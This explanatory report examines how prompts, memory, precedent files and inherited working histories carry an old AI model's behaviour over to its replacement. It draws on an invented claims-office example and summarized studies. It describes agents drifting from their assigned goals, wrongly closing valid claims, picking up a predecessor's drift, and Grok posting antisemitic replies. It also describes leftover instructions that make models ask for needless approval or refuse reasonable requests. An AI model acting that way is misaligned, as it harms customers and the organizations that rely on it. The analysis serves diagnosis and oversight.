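# Carryover of prompts, memory and workflows when an organization changes AI models

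## What a model swap tests, and what it leaves in place

Many organizations now give work to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads a case, chooses an action and carries it out through other software. When an agent misbehaves, one way to look for the cause is a swap test, which means replacing the old model with a differently trained new model, leaving the job as it was, and watching whether the misbehavior continues. The misbehavior at issue here is drift, a lasting departure from what the organization's leaders or written rules direct.

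Most model swaps happen because a supplier withdraws a model or a newer one costs less. Verint, which sells software to customer-service centers, has more than a dozen products built on language models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company is forced to replace models roughly every 12 months, and each replacement affects every product that used the withdrawn model. This is one company's experience, but any firm that rents its models from an outside host depends on that host's schedule. An organization with a drifting agent will therefore often run a swap test without planning one. Somebody checks for the drift again after the replacement, and the comparison seems to show what caused it.

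The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. If the old model caused the drift, the drift should stop when the old model goes.
2. The old model went, and the drift continued at a similar rate. (Call this persistence.)
3. So the old model did not cause it.
4. The organization's targets stayed the same, that is, the metrics, thresholds and rewards by which it judges the agent and the people who run it. So the cause lies in those incentives.

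The logic from the first line to the third is fine. The trouble is in the first line, which holds only if the old model's influence leaves together with the model. The argument needs a premise that it never states: nothing else that the old model shaped stayed behind. (It also needs the new model not to bring the same fault from its own training, which is why the test calls for a differently trained one.)

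In ordinary practice, an agent's setup nearly always carries over when the model changes. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) observes that operators typically reload the same role description, memory and rules onto the replacement and expect the agent to behave as before. Similarly, a person who takes over a departed colleague's job works from that colleague's templates and handover notes.

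### One wrong closure

This example and its figures are invented. A home insurer's claims office relies on an AI agent that reads each claim, writes to the customer for missing documents, and then pays the claim, passes it to a human adjuster or closes it without payment. The office's written rule allows a claim to be closed for missing documents only after two reminders and thirty days. But management judges the agent and its operators on speed, with a target of closing the median claim within ten days. An audit finds that the agent wrongly closes about 6 in every 100 valid claims, usually for lack of a document that the customer had already sent.

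In one of these closures, in March, a customer claims for a burst pipe and emails a photo of the plumber's invoice instead of using the upload form. The old model checks the form, finds no attachment, and closes the claim as abandoned on day nine. The customer does not complain. At the end of the month, a scheduled job picks out claims that closed within ten days and drew no complaint, and the old model writes a two-line summary of each for a precedent file. The entry for this claim is "Burst pipe, no invoice on upload form by day 9. Closed as abandoned." It contains nothing about the email because the old model never looked there.

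In June the insurer replaces the model but keeps the precedent file, since nobody thinks of it as part of the model. In July another customer with a burst pipe emails a photo of an invoice. The office's software searches the file for similar claims, finds the March entry and pastes it into the new model's prompt as an example of how the office handles such cases. The new model closes the claim on day nine. The auditors again find 6 in 100, and conclude that the speed target must be the cause, because two different models made the same mistake under it.

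They may be right, since a ten-day target could push any model toward hasty closures. But the new model's input included a worked example of this exact error, written by its predecessor, and nobody in the office has seen how the new model behaves without one.

The incentives are indirectly at fault, because the job that fills the precedent file selects fast closures to meet management's demand for speed. That explains how the problem arose, but the purpose of the test was to find out which repair would work. If the insurer relaxes the target and keeps the file, the March entry will still turn up in the prompt the next time a pipe bursts. Deleting the file without changing the target would leave the pressure for speed in place.

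### What the agent consists of besides the model

A language model retains nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as stateless, with access only to what the surrounding software puts back into the prompt each time. That software, often called the harness, selects the material for each step, carries out the action the model proposes, and feeds the result back in. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, covers most of the parts listed below. The list also includes procedures and tests, because they too remain after the model is replaced.

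| Part | What it is | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before every case | Rules on tone, payment limits and closures |
| Examples | Sample cases with approved answers | Five past decisions with their letters |
| Conversation history | The messages, actions and results so far on a case | The record of a claim still open on the day of the swap |
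| Memory | Notes that persist from one case to the next | "Customers rarely answer a second reminder" |
| Retrieval store | A searchable collection from which the software fetches passages relevant to the current case | The precedent file |
| Tools | Other programs the agent can call, with their descriptions and settings | Upload-form lookup; email search, off by default |
| Procedures | The fixed order of steps and the division of work with staff | Check the form, send a reminder, close |
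| Tests | Cases with expected results that a new version must pass | 200 old claims, with the old model's decisions as the answer key |

Unlike the other material left in place, the tests are something the model may never see in its daily work. They still affect which model is used, because operators release whichever version passes. If the stored reference answers came from the old model, a new model can decide a claim correctly and still fail because its answer differs.

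Much of an agent's behavior sometimes comes from these parts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, run with two harnesses. At the same reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 98.6% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. These scores measure capability, so they don't show that misconduct would change by a similar amount.

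The experiment by Kang and colleagues is closer to the claims office. They tested three models on workplace dilemmas in which, for example, the agent faced pressure from a manager or a deadline to break a rule. Each model was tested with and without a page of added text, which contained a persona committed to the rules and three remembered episodes of resisting pressure. Gemma 4 31B stayed within the rules in 97.1% of runs with the text and 91.2% without it. With the text, the rate for one of the other models rose by 1.2 percentage points and the rate for the other fell by 0.2, both within the noise. So the same kept text can noticeably change one model's behavior and have no detectable effect on another's. However, none of the models had accumulated the text through its own work, so the experiment does not measure how text left by an old model affects its successor.

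Their notation helps to show what is missing from the auditors' comparison. They write an agent as a triple (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ the external state, such as persona and memory, and P the protocol for presenting the task. A swap changes M and holds the other two fixed. Let r be the rate of wrong closures, and fold P into Σ for brevity. The auditors compared

r(M_old, Σ_old) with r(M_new, Σ_old).

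In a working office, though, Σ_old is partly the old model's product. Call it carried-over state: everything outside the model that took shape under the old model and that the organization kept. Carryover is the part of the new model's behavior that this state causes, which makes it a difference between two rates for the same model:

carryover = r(M_new, Σ_old) − r(M_new, Σ_clean),

where Σ_clean is state that somebody has rebuilt without the old model's influence. The auditors have no value for the last term. If it is 1 in 100, carried-over state accounts for five of the six points. If it is 6 in 100, it accounts for none. Their two audits would look identical in both cases, and only a further arm of the test, run on rebuilt state, can tell them apart.

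### How an item takes on the old model's mark

The simplest way is that the old model wrote it, as with the March entry. Agents write a good deal of their own material. Anthropic describes agents that keep a notes file outside the prompt and reread it later, and software that has the model summarize a long conversation and then continue from the summary. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM pipeline that extracts one to three short lessons from each of an agent's past runs, merges them into guidelines and supplies these to the agent in later runs. IBM uses it in its watsonx Orchestrate platform.

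The model that writes notes determines what they leave out and how the rest is worded, as Goyal and Ray (2026) point out in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, so the notes are not a neutral record. A later reader cannot recover a dropped fact from the notes. This problem affects the old model's summary of a claim but not the customer's original email.

Experiments on working histories provide evidence against the unstated premise. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to adopt patterns of reasoning and action from a history that another model produced. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that models that kept to their goal when working alone often drifted after taking over from a weaker agent that had drifted.

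Other items reflect the old model because people wrote them to correct it. Suppose that in its first weeks the claims agent asked customers for the same receipt four times. An operator adds a line to the system prompt: "Do not keep asking for documents. If something is missing, move to a decision." This is a compensating instruction, a line that corrects one model's habit. A new model without that habit still receives the line and may well interpret it as permission to close claims early.

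Anthropic advises developers to start with a minimal prompt and add instructions and examples in response to the failures they see in testing. This is sensible advice, but it means that some of the prompt's instructions are there to correct one model's failings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every old instruction, because older prompts often over-specify the process for earlier models, which needed more help staying on track.

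Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newest models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. That figure doesn't show how many of the deleted lines were corrections, and a coding evaluation wouldn't detect every change in behavior that the old lines had been causing.

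The old model's influence is harder to see when people kept an item simply because it worked with that model, even if nobody wrote it with that model in mind. For example, the claims office may have tried showing the agent three, five and ten precedents, and kept three because the old model was fastest that way. The "3" in the settings file may be specific to the old model, even though it looks neutral. In tests by Jayaram and colleagues, a strong model kept improving as they added guidelines, while a weak model gained less from the full set than from a small selected subset. They conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. An investigator who searches the office's files for text written by or about the old model will miss that setting.

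Suppliers' advice on whether to keep old material varies with the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model performs well on existing prompts for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which is a fair reason to leave them alone. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.5, quoted in April by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), recommended starting the migration from "a fresh baseline". Both suppliers are advising on performance, and a claims prompt can work very quickly while still carrying the habit the insurer wants to remove.

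### Two routes to misleading persistence

Drift can outlast the old model in two ways. It can pass to the new model through carried-over state, even if operators haven't tuned the new model to meet the targets. It can also persist through re-tuning, when operators change the new model's prompts, settings or training until it meets the targets.

Suppose the insurer deletes the precedent file and the agent's notes, rewrites the prompt from the office's rules, and turns on the email search. The new model now finds the emailed invoices and waits the full thirty days. Wrong closures fall to 1 in 100, and the median time to closure rises to nineteen days. Over the next six weeks, the operators, whose reviews depend on the ten-day figure, shorten the wait between reminders, add a sentence to the prompt about being decisive, and turn the email search off again because it is slow. The median returns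 to ten days and wrong closures to 6 in 100. An auditor who compares the month before the swap with the third month after it sees persistence, although the old model's files played no part in it.

In this version, the targets matter because they led the operators to edit the prompt. But the auditors were still wrong to conclude that any model will close valid claims when the office judges it on speed. The new model worked under the same stated target and did not close valid claims until the operators edited its prompt. The remedy therefore has to cover who may edit the prompt and what they must check besides speed.

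The ten-day threshold is also suspect. If management based it on the old model's results, and the old model achieved those partly by closing claims it should have paid, a model that follows the written rule may be unable to meet it. In that case, the threshold preserves the effect of the old model's conduct, because operators re-tune every later model to meet it.

Both routes can operate in the same office, but they take effect at different speeds. Carried-over state affects the new model's work from the first claim it handles. Re-tuning takes time, so the wrong-closure rate drops after the swap and then climbs back as the edits accumulate. Two audits several months apart will miss that drop, but a weekly count, kept with a dated list of changes to the prompt and settings, would show it.

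## Checking the prompts, tool settings and procedures written for the old model

Prompts, tool settings and written procedures are the easiest carried-over material to inspect. A system prompt may be a few pages long, and someone can read it in an afternoon. But reading it rarely shows which lines matter, because a line that causes trouble may look harmless.

### How text and settings carry behavior

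Direct instructions are the simplest case. Suppose the claims office's prompt includes the line "Treat the upload form as the full record of a customer's documents." Any model that follows instructions will overlook emailed invoices, and one that follows instructions more closely will overlook them more consistently. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, so a line that an older model partly ignored may take full effect after the change.

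Worked examples in a prompt can pass the old model's behavior to the new one, because models imitate examples. The office's prompt includes five past decisions with their letters. If the old model closed three of those claims before day ten, the new model may copy that timing, despite the thirty-day rule earlier in the same prompt. Someone who checks only the instructions will miss this conflict.

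Tool permissions limit what a model can do, regardless of how it tends to behave. If email search is turned off, for example, the new model cannot search for a customer's invoice there, though it could still ask the customer whether they sent one some other way.

Settings left at their defaults cause the opposite problem, because they can change with the model. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, defaults to none in GPT-5.2 and to medium in GPT-5.5. An office that never set it would therefore change both the model and the reasoning effort when it switched. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that, starting with that model, the company's interface places top-level instructions after the rest of the input, so the same text can reach the new model in a different order.

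Approval steps often reflect how far people trusted one particular model. For example, a claims office might have had human adjusters approve every closure at first, then dropped the check after the old model's first 200 closures looked sound. The new model then closes claims without review because of the old model's record, and any mistakes it makes can reach the customer.

The old model may also have written scripts and skill files, which hold instructions the agent opens for a particular kind of task. A script that checks only the upload form and prints "no invoice" gives the same wrong answer whichever model runs it. Skill files work like any other instructions, but operators who didn't write them may never have read them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends auditing them because GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to their contents than earlier models. Unclear or conflicting guidance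 in one file may make the model pause and block work early.

### The same fault for a different reason

The upload-form line carries the drift over to the new model, since both models make the same mistake by following it. An instruction written to offset a habit of the old model can lead to a similar number of mistakes in a different way. In the claims office, the new model follows the old correction "Do not keep asking for documents" too strictly and closes claims after one reminder.

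An audit that counts only wrong closures may find 6 in 100 both times. But the old model was overlooking emails, and the new one is giving up on customers too soon. Recording the reason for each wrong closure would reveal the difference. So would removing the line and running both models on the same old claims:

| Line removed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat the upload form as the full record" | Fewer wrong closures | Fewer wrong closures |
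| "Do not keep asking for documents" | Repeated requests return; wrong closures change little | Fewer wrong closures |

If the diagnosis is right, the test should give these results. The test needs the old model, so the office has to run it before the supplier withdraws that model.

One real compensating instruction with a known history comes from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On 28 April 2026, Willison recorded a line in the standing instructions that Codex gives to GPT-5.5. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

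OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gave the reason a day later. The company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures while training its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added the prompt line to suppress the habit.

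A model trained after that repair should not need the line. Leaving it in would probably do little harm, though the agent might avoid a suitable animal name in a children's game. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line, so anyone can compare the two versions. An ordinary company is unlikely to document the corrections in its prompts so well.

A new model can also pick up an old habit in training if it comes from the same supplier, and checking prompts cannot reveal this. According to OpenAI's account, the company reused answers written by its models as training examples, and many of the examples used for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins or gremlins.

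xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, added compensating instructions in July 2025. Its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for the views of the company's founder, Elon Musk, before it answered a contested question. Willison found a new prompt line that told it to rely on its own independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that a fix to the model itself was "in the works", so the line had a natural expiry date. Another addition told Grok to avoid searching the web for questions about its own identity or behavior, and xAI later appended "even when asked". A successor without the original fault could take that as a reason to refuse a reasonable request for news about Grok.

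OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes milder cases. Repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions, and "Be concise" can make its answers too short because it already writes more concisely than GPT-5.5.

### How much the same text changes different models

Kang and colleagues measured how much the effect of a fixed text depends on the model that receives it. They used 96 items from PACT, a benchmark of workplace dilemmas with marked correct choices. The items cover one scenario in each of 12 regulated fields. Each scenario appears under four conditions (no pressure, urgency, a manager's urging, and an argument that the rule doesn't apply) and in two modes, one that states the rules and one that adds an explicit order to comply.

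Each run had three turns, in which the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, presented the dilemma, and then challenged the model's choice. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

The experiment compared four conditions:

- The model received the added text, with its persona and remembered episodes.
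- It received the same text in a fresh session, which measured how much results vary by chance.
- It received only the benchmark's own role and rules.
- It received the added text plus a paragraph stating that its backend had changed and that it should hold to its documented identity.

Testing three models under four conditions on 96 items, five times each, took 5,760 runs. In this table, the DeepSeek and GLM rates without the text are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

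| Model | Followed the rules with the text | Without the text | Effect of the text in points (95% interval) | Change in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | 91.2% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | 94.0% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) | 0.5 |

The extra paragraph about the changed backend made no clear difference to any of the models.

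After a swap from DeepSeek to Gemma, violations fall from 5.5% to 2.9% with the text in place, but rise from 6.7% to 8.8% without it. Keeping the text can therefore change whether an auditor judges the new model better or worse than the old one, although these gaps are small and the paper doesn't test the second one for significance.

If an organization swapped GLM for DeepSeek, violations would appear to persist, at 6.2% before and 5.5% after. But removing the text barely changes either rate, so there is no sign that it was sustaining the violations. This is a reason not to assume that kept text causes every fault that survives a swap.

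The text also had a larger effect under pressure. It raised Gemma's compliance by 10.0 points when somebody argued that the rule didn't apply, compared with 4.1 points when there was no pressure. The paper treats these subgroup results as exploratory, but they are a good reason to include difficult cases when checking any prompt.

The models' stated commitment to the rules was useless for telling them apart. Every model scored at least 4 out of 5 on this measure in every run, with or without the text. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question might have revealed differences, but the general question that an operator would naturally ask did not.

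The study's main limitation for a swap test is that the added text came from the researchers rather than a drifting model. The text also encouraged good conduct, and text that encourages bad conduct might have a stronger or weaker effect. The dilemmas were multiple-choice, and one model judged all of them. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. This matters little for the effect on Gemma but more for the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek with the text, where the interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points.

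### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a set of deprecated instructions that an update had brought back into use on the night of 7 July. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI called it "independent of the underlying language model", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

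According to the statement, xAI found the cause through ablations, removing parts of a system to see what changes. It named three instructions to Grok: to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that the instruction about tone, which out of context reads like ordinary style advice, had made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

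Outsiders who read the published prompt had suspected different lines from the ones xAI blamed. On 10 July Willison guessed at two passages, one of which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, drew attention to the same instruction. These were sensible guesses, but Willison later noted that the lines xAI blamed were missing from the prompts it had published, so outsiders couldn't repeat xAI's test.

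xAI's claim that the model was not involved is harder to accept. Willison quotes an objection from Ian Bicking that a small prompt change does not push other models into Nazism, so Grok must have had looser safeguards to begin with. Czopek, writing before the statement, also thought that Grok's training had probably played a part. If xAI's account of its ablations is right, the lines made a difference to this model. To learn whether the model mattered too, somebody would have to give the same lines to a different one. The text and the model may each have been necessary, and in that case replacing either would have stopped the posts.

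### Keep the prompt or start afresh

Suppliers' migration guides differ on how to handle prompts written for the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, from December 2025, recommends that developers switch the model first, keep the prompt functionally the same, match the old reasoning effort, and run their usual tests. They then edit the prompt only if results get worse. The stated purpose is to test the model change separately from prompt edits. The procedure does that well, but it leaves every inherited line in place, so the comparison cannot reveal carryover.

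Four months later, OpenAI recommended starting GPT-5.5 from a fresh baseline, the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires. This removes most of the carryover from the prompt. But it changes the prompt and the model at the same time, so if the drift stops, the office won't know which change stopped it.

The GPT-5.6 guide recommends starting with a prompt and tools that already work, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests after each removal. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the text that the model processed by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional. The method is more useful to an investigator than the reported gains, provided that the tests measure the misconduct being investigated. For example, a claims office that tests only for speed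 might remove the instruction that tells its agent to wait thirty days.

Anthropic's advice that existing prompts work well on Opus 5 apparently has exceptions. *Your AI Instructions Have a Shelf Life*, a post by Magnet, which sells help with managing prompts, reports that Anthropic also tells developers to delete old instructions that ask the model to double-check its work, because they make Opus 5 check too much. The post adds that Google's Gemini 3 guide recommends removing old temperature settings, which control how random the model's wording is, because they can cause looping.

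An office can follow both kinds of advice by running the new model twice on the same claims, once with the inherited prompt and once with a fresh one. It can then compare the old and new models on the inherited prompt to see the effect of changing the model, and compare the new model's two runs to see the effect of keeping the old prompt.

### A line-by-line check

If the fresh prompt lowers the rate of wrong closures, the office still has to find out which lines caused the change. The procedure below uses copies of past claims so that tests don't send letters to customers.

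1. Save everything the model receives on a real case, including tool descriptions, settings and skill files. Take it from the request log, because the file that people call "the prompt" may be incomplete, as it was for Grok. The supplier may add text as well: in August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's interface, without supplying it, and got the right answer.

2. List every line, including hints, remarks on style and examples. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide*, written for GPT-4.1, shows how to have a model extract the instructions from a prompt. Its sample request asks only for mandatory instructions and skips suggestions, so it could miss a line like "keep it engaging".

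3. Find the date, author and reason for each line. A version history makes this quick. Willison, for example, turned Anthropic's published prompts into dated files so that he could see what changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lines that somebody added while the old model was in use deserve attention first, especially if nobody remembers why. A line that restates the office's written rule can usually stay.

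4. Remove suspect lines and rerun the same claims. Begin with groups, then test single lines within any group that makes a difference. Also run the model once with all the suspect lines removed, because two lines that give the same order can cover for each other, and removing either one alone will then change nothing. Keep the statement of the ten-day target throughout. Removing it would test the incentive instead.

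5. Count what the agent did: which claims it closed, on what day, and after which searches and reminders.

Small samples will give misleading results. Before removing anything, the office should run the unchanged setup twice to see how much the rate of wrong closures varies by chance. By the standard calculation, it needs about 200 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6 wrong closures in 100 to 1, and about 1,900 for each version to detect a fall from 6 to 4. Repeated runs of one claim help to average out the model's randomness, but they don't count as new claims.

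The model can help narrow the search. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide includes a prompt that tells the model, whenever a skill file makes it pause or leave work unfinished, to name the file and quote the instruction responsible. An operator could adapt this prompt to early closures. The model's explanation of its own behavior may be wrong, so the operator should test it by removing the quoted line and counting closures again. After the check, the operator should also remove the request for explanations from the prompt so that it isn't carried over to the next model.

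## Checking working histories handed to the new model

On the day of the swap, the claims office still has a few hundred open claims. For each one, the agent's software has kept a working history of the messages, the old model's actions and their results, and sometimes its reasoning. When a customer next writes, the software sends this history to the new model, which takes over the claim partway through.

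The new model needs much of this record, such as the date of the last reminder, but the record also shows how the old model worked. In one claim, the old model checked the upload form, found nothing, sent a single reminder and noted "No invoice received. Close on day nine." The new model may follow that note even though it is not an instruction and contradicts the thirty-day rule in the prompt.

### Why a model continues the pattern

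A language model works by continuing the text it is given, so a working history can set an example in the same way as the sample decisions in the office's prompt, even though nobody intended the history to do so. A long history can contain dozens of these examples, while the rule is stated in only one line.

The software may also present the old model's turns as the agent's own, so the new model treats earlier conclusions as settled. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues at the bank NatWest (2026) measured how this can affect a single reply. They had one model write every reply in a dialogue except the last, which a second model wrote, and compared this with a dialogue in which the second model wrote every reply. They repeated the comparison for every pairing of nine models.

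In one task, the models answered ten questions about a passage. The passage stayed in the prompt, so the last model could always check it. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by about 4 points out of 100 when GPT-5-nano had given the earlier answers. The researchers attribute this to the last model sometimes staying consistent with earlier answers, for example about whom a pronoun referred to, instead of going back to the passage. Likewise, the new model in the claims office may go by the old model's note that no invoice has arrived, even if the customer's email with the invoice is in the record.

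In the other task, which added formatting requirements over three turns, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the first two replies and GPT-5-nano wrote the third. Part of that gain may come from Sonnet's own replies, since the score also depends on how well the first model met the early requirements.

Most pairings showed no clear effect. Across both tasks, 34 of 144 changes of model made a difference that was significant at the 95% level, where chance alone would give about 7. Khraishi and colleagues then split the effect of model A's history on model B into parts:

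Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε

Here μ is the average effect of changing models, α_A is how much A's histories help or harm whichever model follows, β_B is how B responds to other models' histories, and ε is the remainder. This sum accounted for 70% of the variation in one task and 74% in the other.

The α values were moderately correlated across the two tasks, at about 0.6, but the β values were only weakly correlated, at about 0.2. These correlations are rough because they come from only nine models. They are still a reason not to choose a new model based on how well it handled other models' histories in somebody else's test, since it may respond differently when the work is insurance claims.

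### Taking over from an agent that had drifted

In experiments by Menon and colleagues, the first agent had abandoned its assigned goal, which is closer to misconduct than a wrong answer about a pronoun. The experiments used a stock-trading simulation from earlier work by Rauno Arike and others, who had found that models drifted from their goals mainly because they matched the pattern in their context.

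The system prompt instructs the agent to maximize a hedge fund's profits and ignore emissions. As the simulation runs, stakeholders' emails and news items push the agent toward environmental investments. The two goals conflict by design, so money that serves one does not serve the other. The drift score at step t is

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total,

where B_system is the amount invested in line with the assigned goal, B_misaligned is the amount invested against it, and B_total is the whole budget. A fund with $70 million in profitable stocks and $30 million in clean ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 40/100 = 0.3. When all the money is invested, the score is simply the share in the wrong stocks. The agent can return to 0 by selling them.

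GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted under this pressure, while drift in the newer models stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps. The researchers then gave each newer model the history of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Each model continued for 10 more steps under the same pressure, with 10 random seeds.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally added to it as soon as they took over. Models that reason before acting resisted the drift better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

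In a harder, two-phase version, the agent had to minimize emissions until the fund reached a target, then switch to profit without a reminder. GPT-4o-mini worked through the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps, making it the only model that resisted drift in every setting. Most models drifted more after 32 steps than after 16, so longer histories may have a stronger effect.

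Some of this drift consisted of old holdings. The newer models put each new budget into profitable stocks but did not sell the clean stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues reasonably count this as drift, because the prompt required the models to use the entire budget for profit, but an auditor running a swap test should count it separately. For example, a new claims agent could decide every new claim correctly but never reopen the ones its predecessor wrongly closed. Counting all wrongly closed claims on the books would make the problem seem to persist, while counting only new decisions would show that it had stopped.

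Rewriting the instructions does not always stop a model from continuing its earlier behavior. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The models in this experiment had produced their own histories, but an office that corrects its prompt on the day it changes models could have the same problem with claims already in progress.

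In tests by Menon and colleagues, a model's obedience to its system prompt was a poor guide to how it would handle an inherited history. They set the profit goal in the system prompt and contradicted it in the next user message. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had readily taken on drift from the history. The Gemini models and standard Sonnet mostly followed the user, even though they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings.

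The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity that pushed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, as a share of the maximum possible. Among models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed noticeable drift in the basic version, and only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully in the two-phase version.

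The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than running a portfolio. Another possible reason is that the old agent's ordering soon disappears as doctors see the patients, while its stocks stay in the portfolio until somebody sells them.

These experiments used few random seeds, and the basic trading takeover relied on a single GPT-4o-mini history. In both takeover settings, the drift was toward behavior a model might favor anyway, such as choosing cleaner investments or treating the sickest first. Drift toward refusing valid claims might carry over to a new model less easily.

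The newer models in these tests all date from 2025, and suppliers have since replaced many of them. The closest later evidence, *ContextEcho* (2026), concerns manner rather than goals. It gave 23 models from ten organizations a long programming transcript from another model and found that they departed from an assistant's usual manner to very different degrees. Reasoning did not explain these differences, since some reasoning and non-reasoning models drifted a lot and others of both kinds drifted little.

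### Habits that pass on without a change of goal

Choi and colleagues used newer models on jobs that ran over several sessions. The agent bought six compatible products on a shared budget, planned a trip for a growing group of travelers, or answered a chain of linked research questions. The researchers swapped the model after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, then compared how the new model worked with how it worked when it had produced the whole history itself.

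For any measurable habit, the shift toward the old model is

π = (v_swap − v_new) / (v_old − v_new),

where v_new and v_old are each model's average on its own history, and v_swap is the new model's average on the old model's history. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the new model has reached the old model's level.

Take the length of search queries in the shopping task. The small model Qwen3.5-4B averages 3.82 words, and its larger relative Qwen3.5-27B averages 8.18. When the larger model inherits the small one's history, its queries shrink to about 4.5 words:

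π = (4.47 − 8.18) / (3.82 − 8.18) = 0.85.

Short queries may do little harm, but ending a shopping session without buying anything, another habit in the same data, looks more like closing claims too early. On its own history, the larger model did this in 1% of sessions, compared with 17% for the small model. On the small model's history, its shift of 0.80 means it moved 80% of the way to the small model's rate, to about 14%. Some of these failures may come from the earlier purchases, which the larger model also inherited, rather than from imitation.

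DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash hardly picked up this habit. With the small model's history, its rate rose from roughly 0% to about 2%, although its queries became much shorter. So one new model can take on a fault that another mostly avoids, even when their histories come from the same source.

Habits also passed between models of similar ability. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B each moved almost 90% of the way toward the other's query length, but their success rates fell by only 2.1 and 0.5 points. An organization that tracks only success rates could miss a clear change in how its agent works.

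Choi and colleagues found that a history inherited from a stronger model generally raised the new model's score, while one from a weaker model generally lowered it. Across three pairs of models, tested in both directions on three tasks, the gap between the old and new models' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the change in the new model's score after it inherited the history.

One possible reason is that a stronger model leaves more correct work behind. To check this, the researchers kept only runs in which the two histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The correlation was still 0.91, but the changes were smaller. For example, when Qwen3.5-27B took over the shopping from Qwen3.5-4B, it lost 33.4 points across all runs and 14.5 in the matched runs. The matched runs covered only 45 of the 150 shopping sequences and may not be typical, so the two losses are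 not strictly comparable.

Both correlations concern task scores, not copied habits. They also somewhat overstate the link, because both quantities subtract the new model's own score. The matched runs do show that a history of correct decisions can still be harmful.

A weaker model's history can sometimes correct a fault in the new model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 52.7% of later physics problems when given Qwen3.5-4B's history, but only 44.9% when given its own, where it more often reasoned until it hit the length limit. This is slight evidence because the physics set has only 20 problem sequences, but it suggests that kept histories can also hide a new model's faults.

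### What editing the history removes, and what it costs

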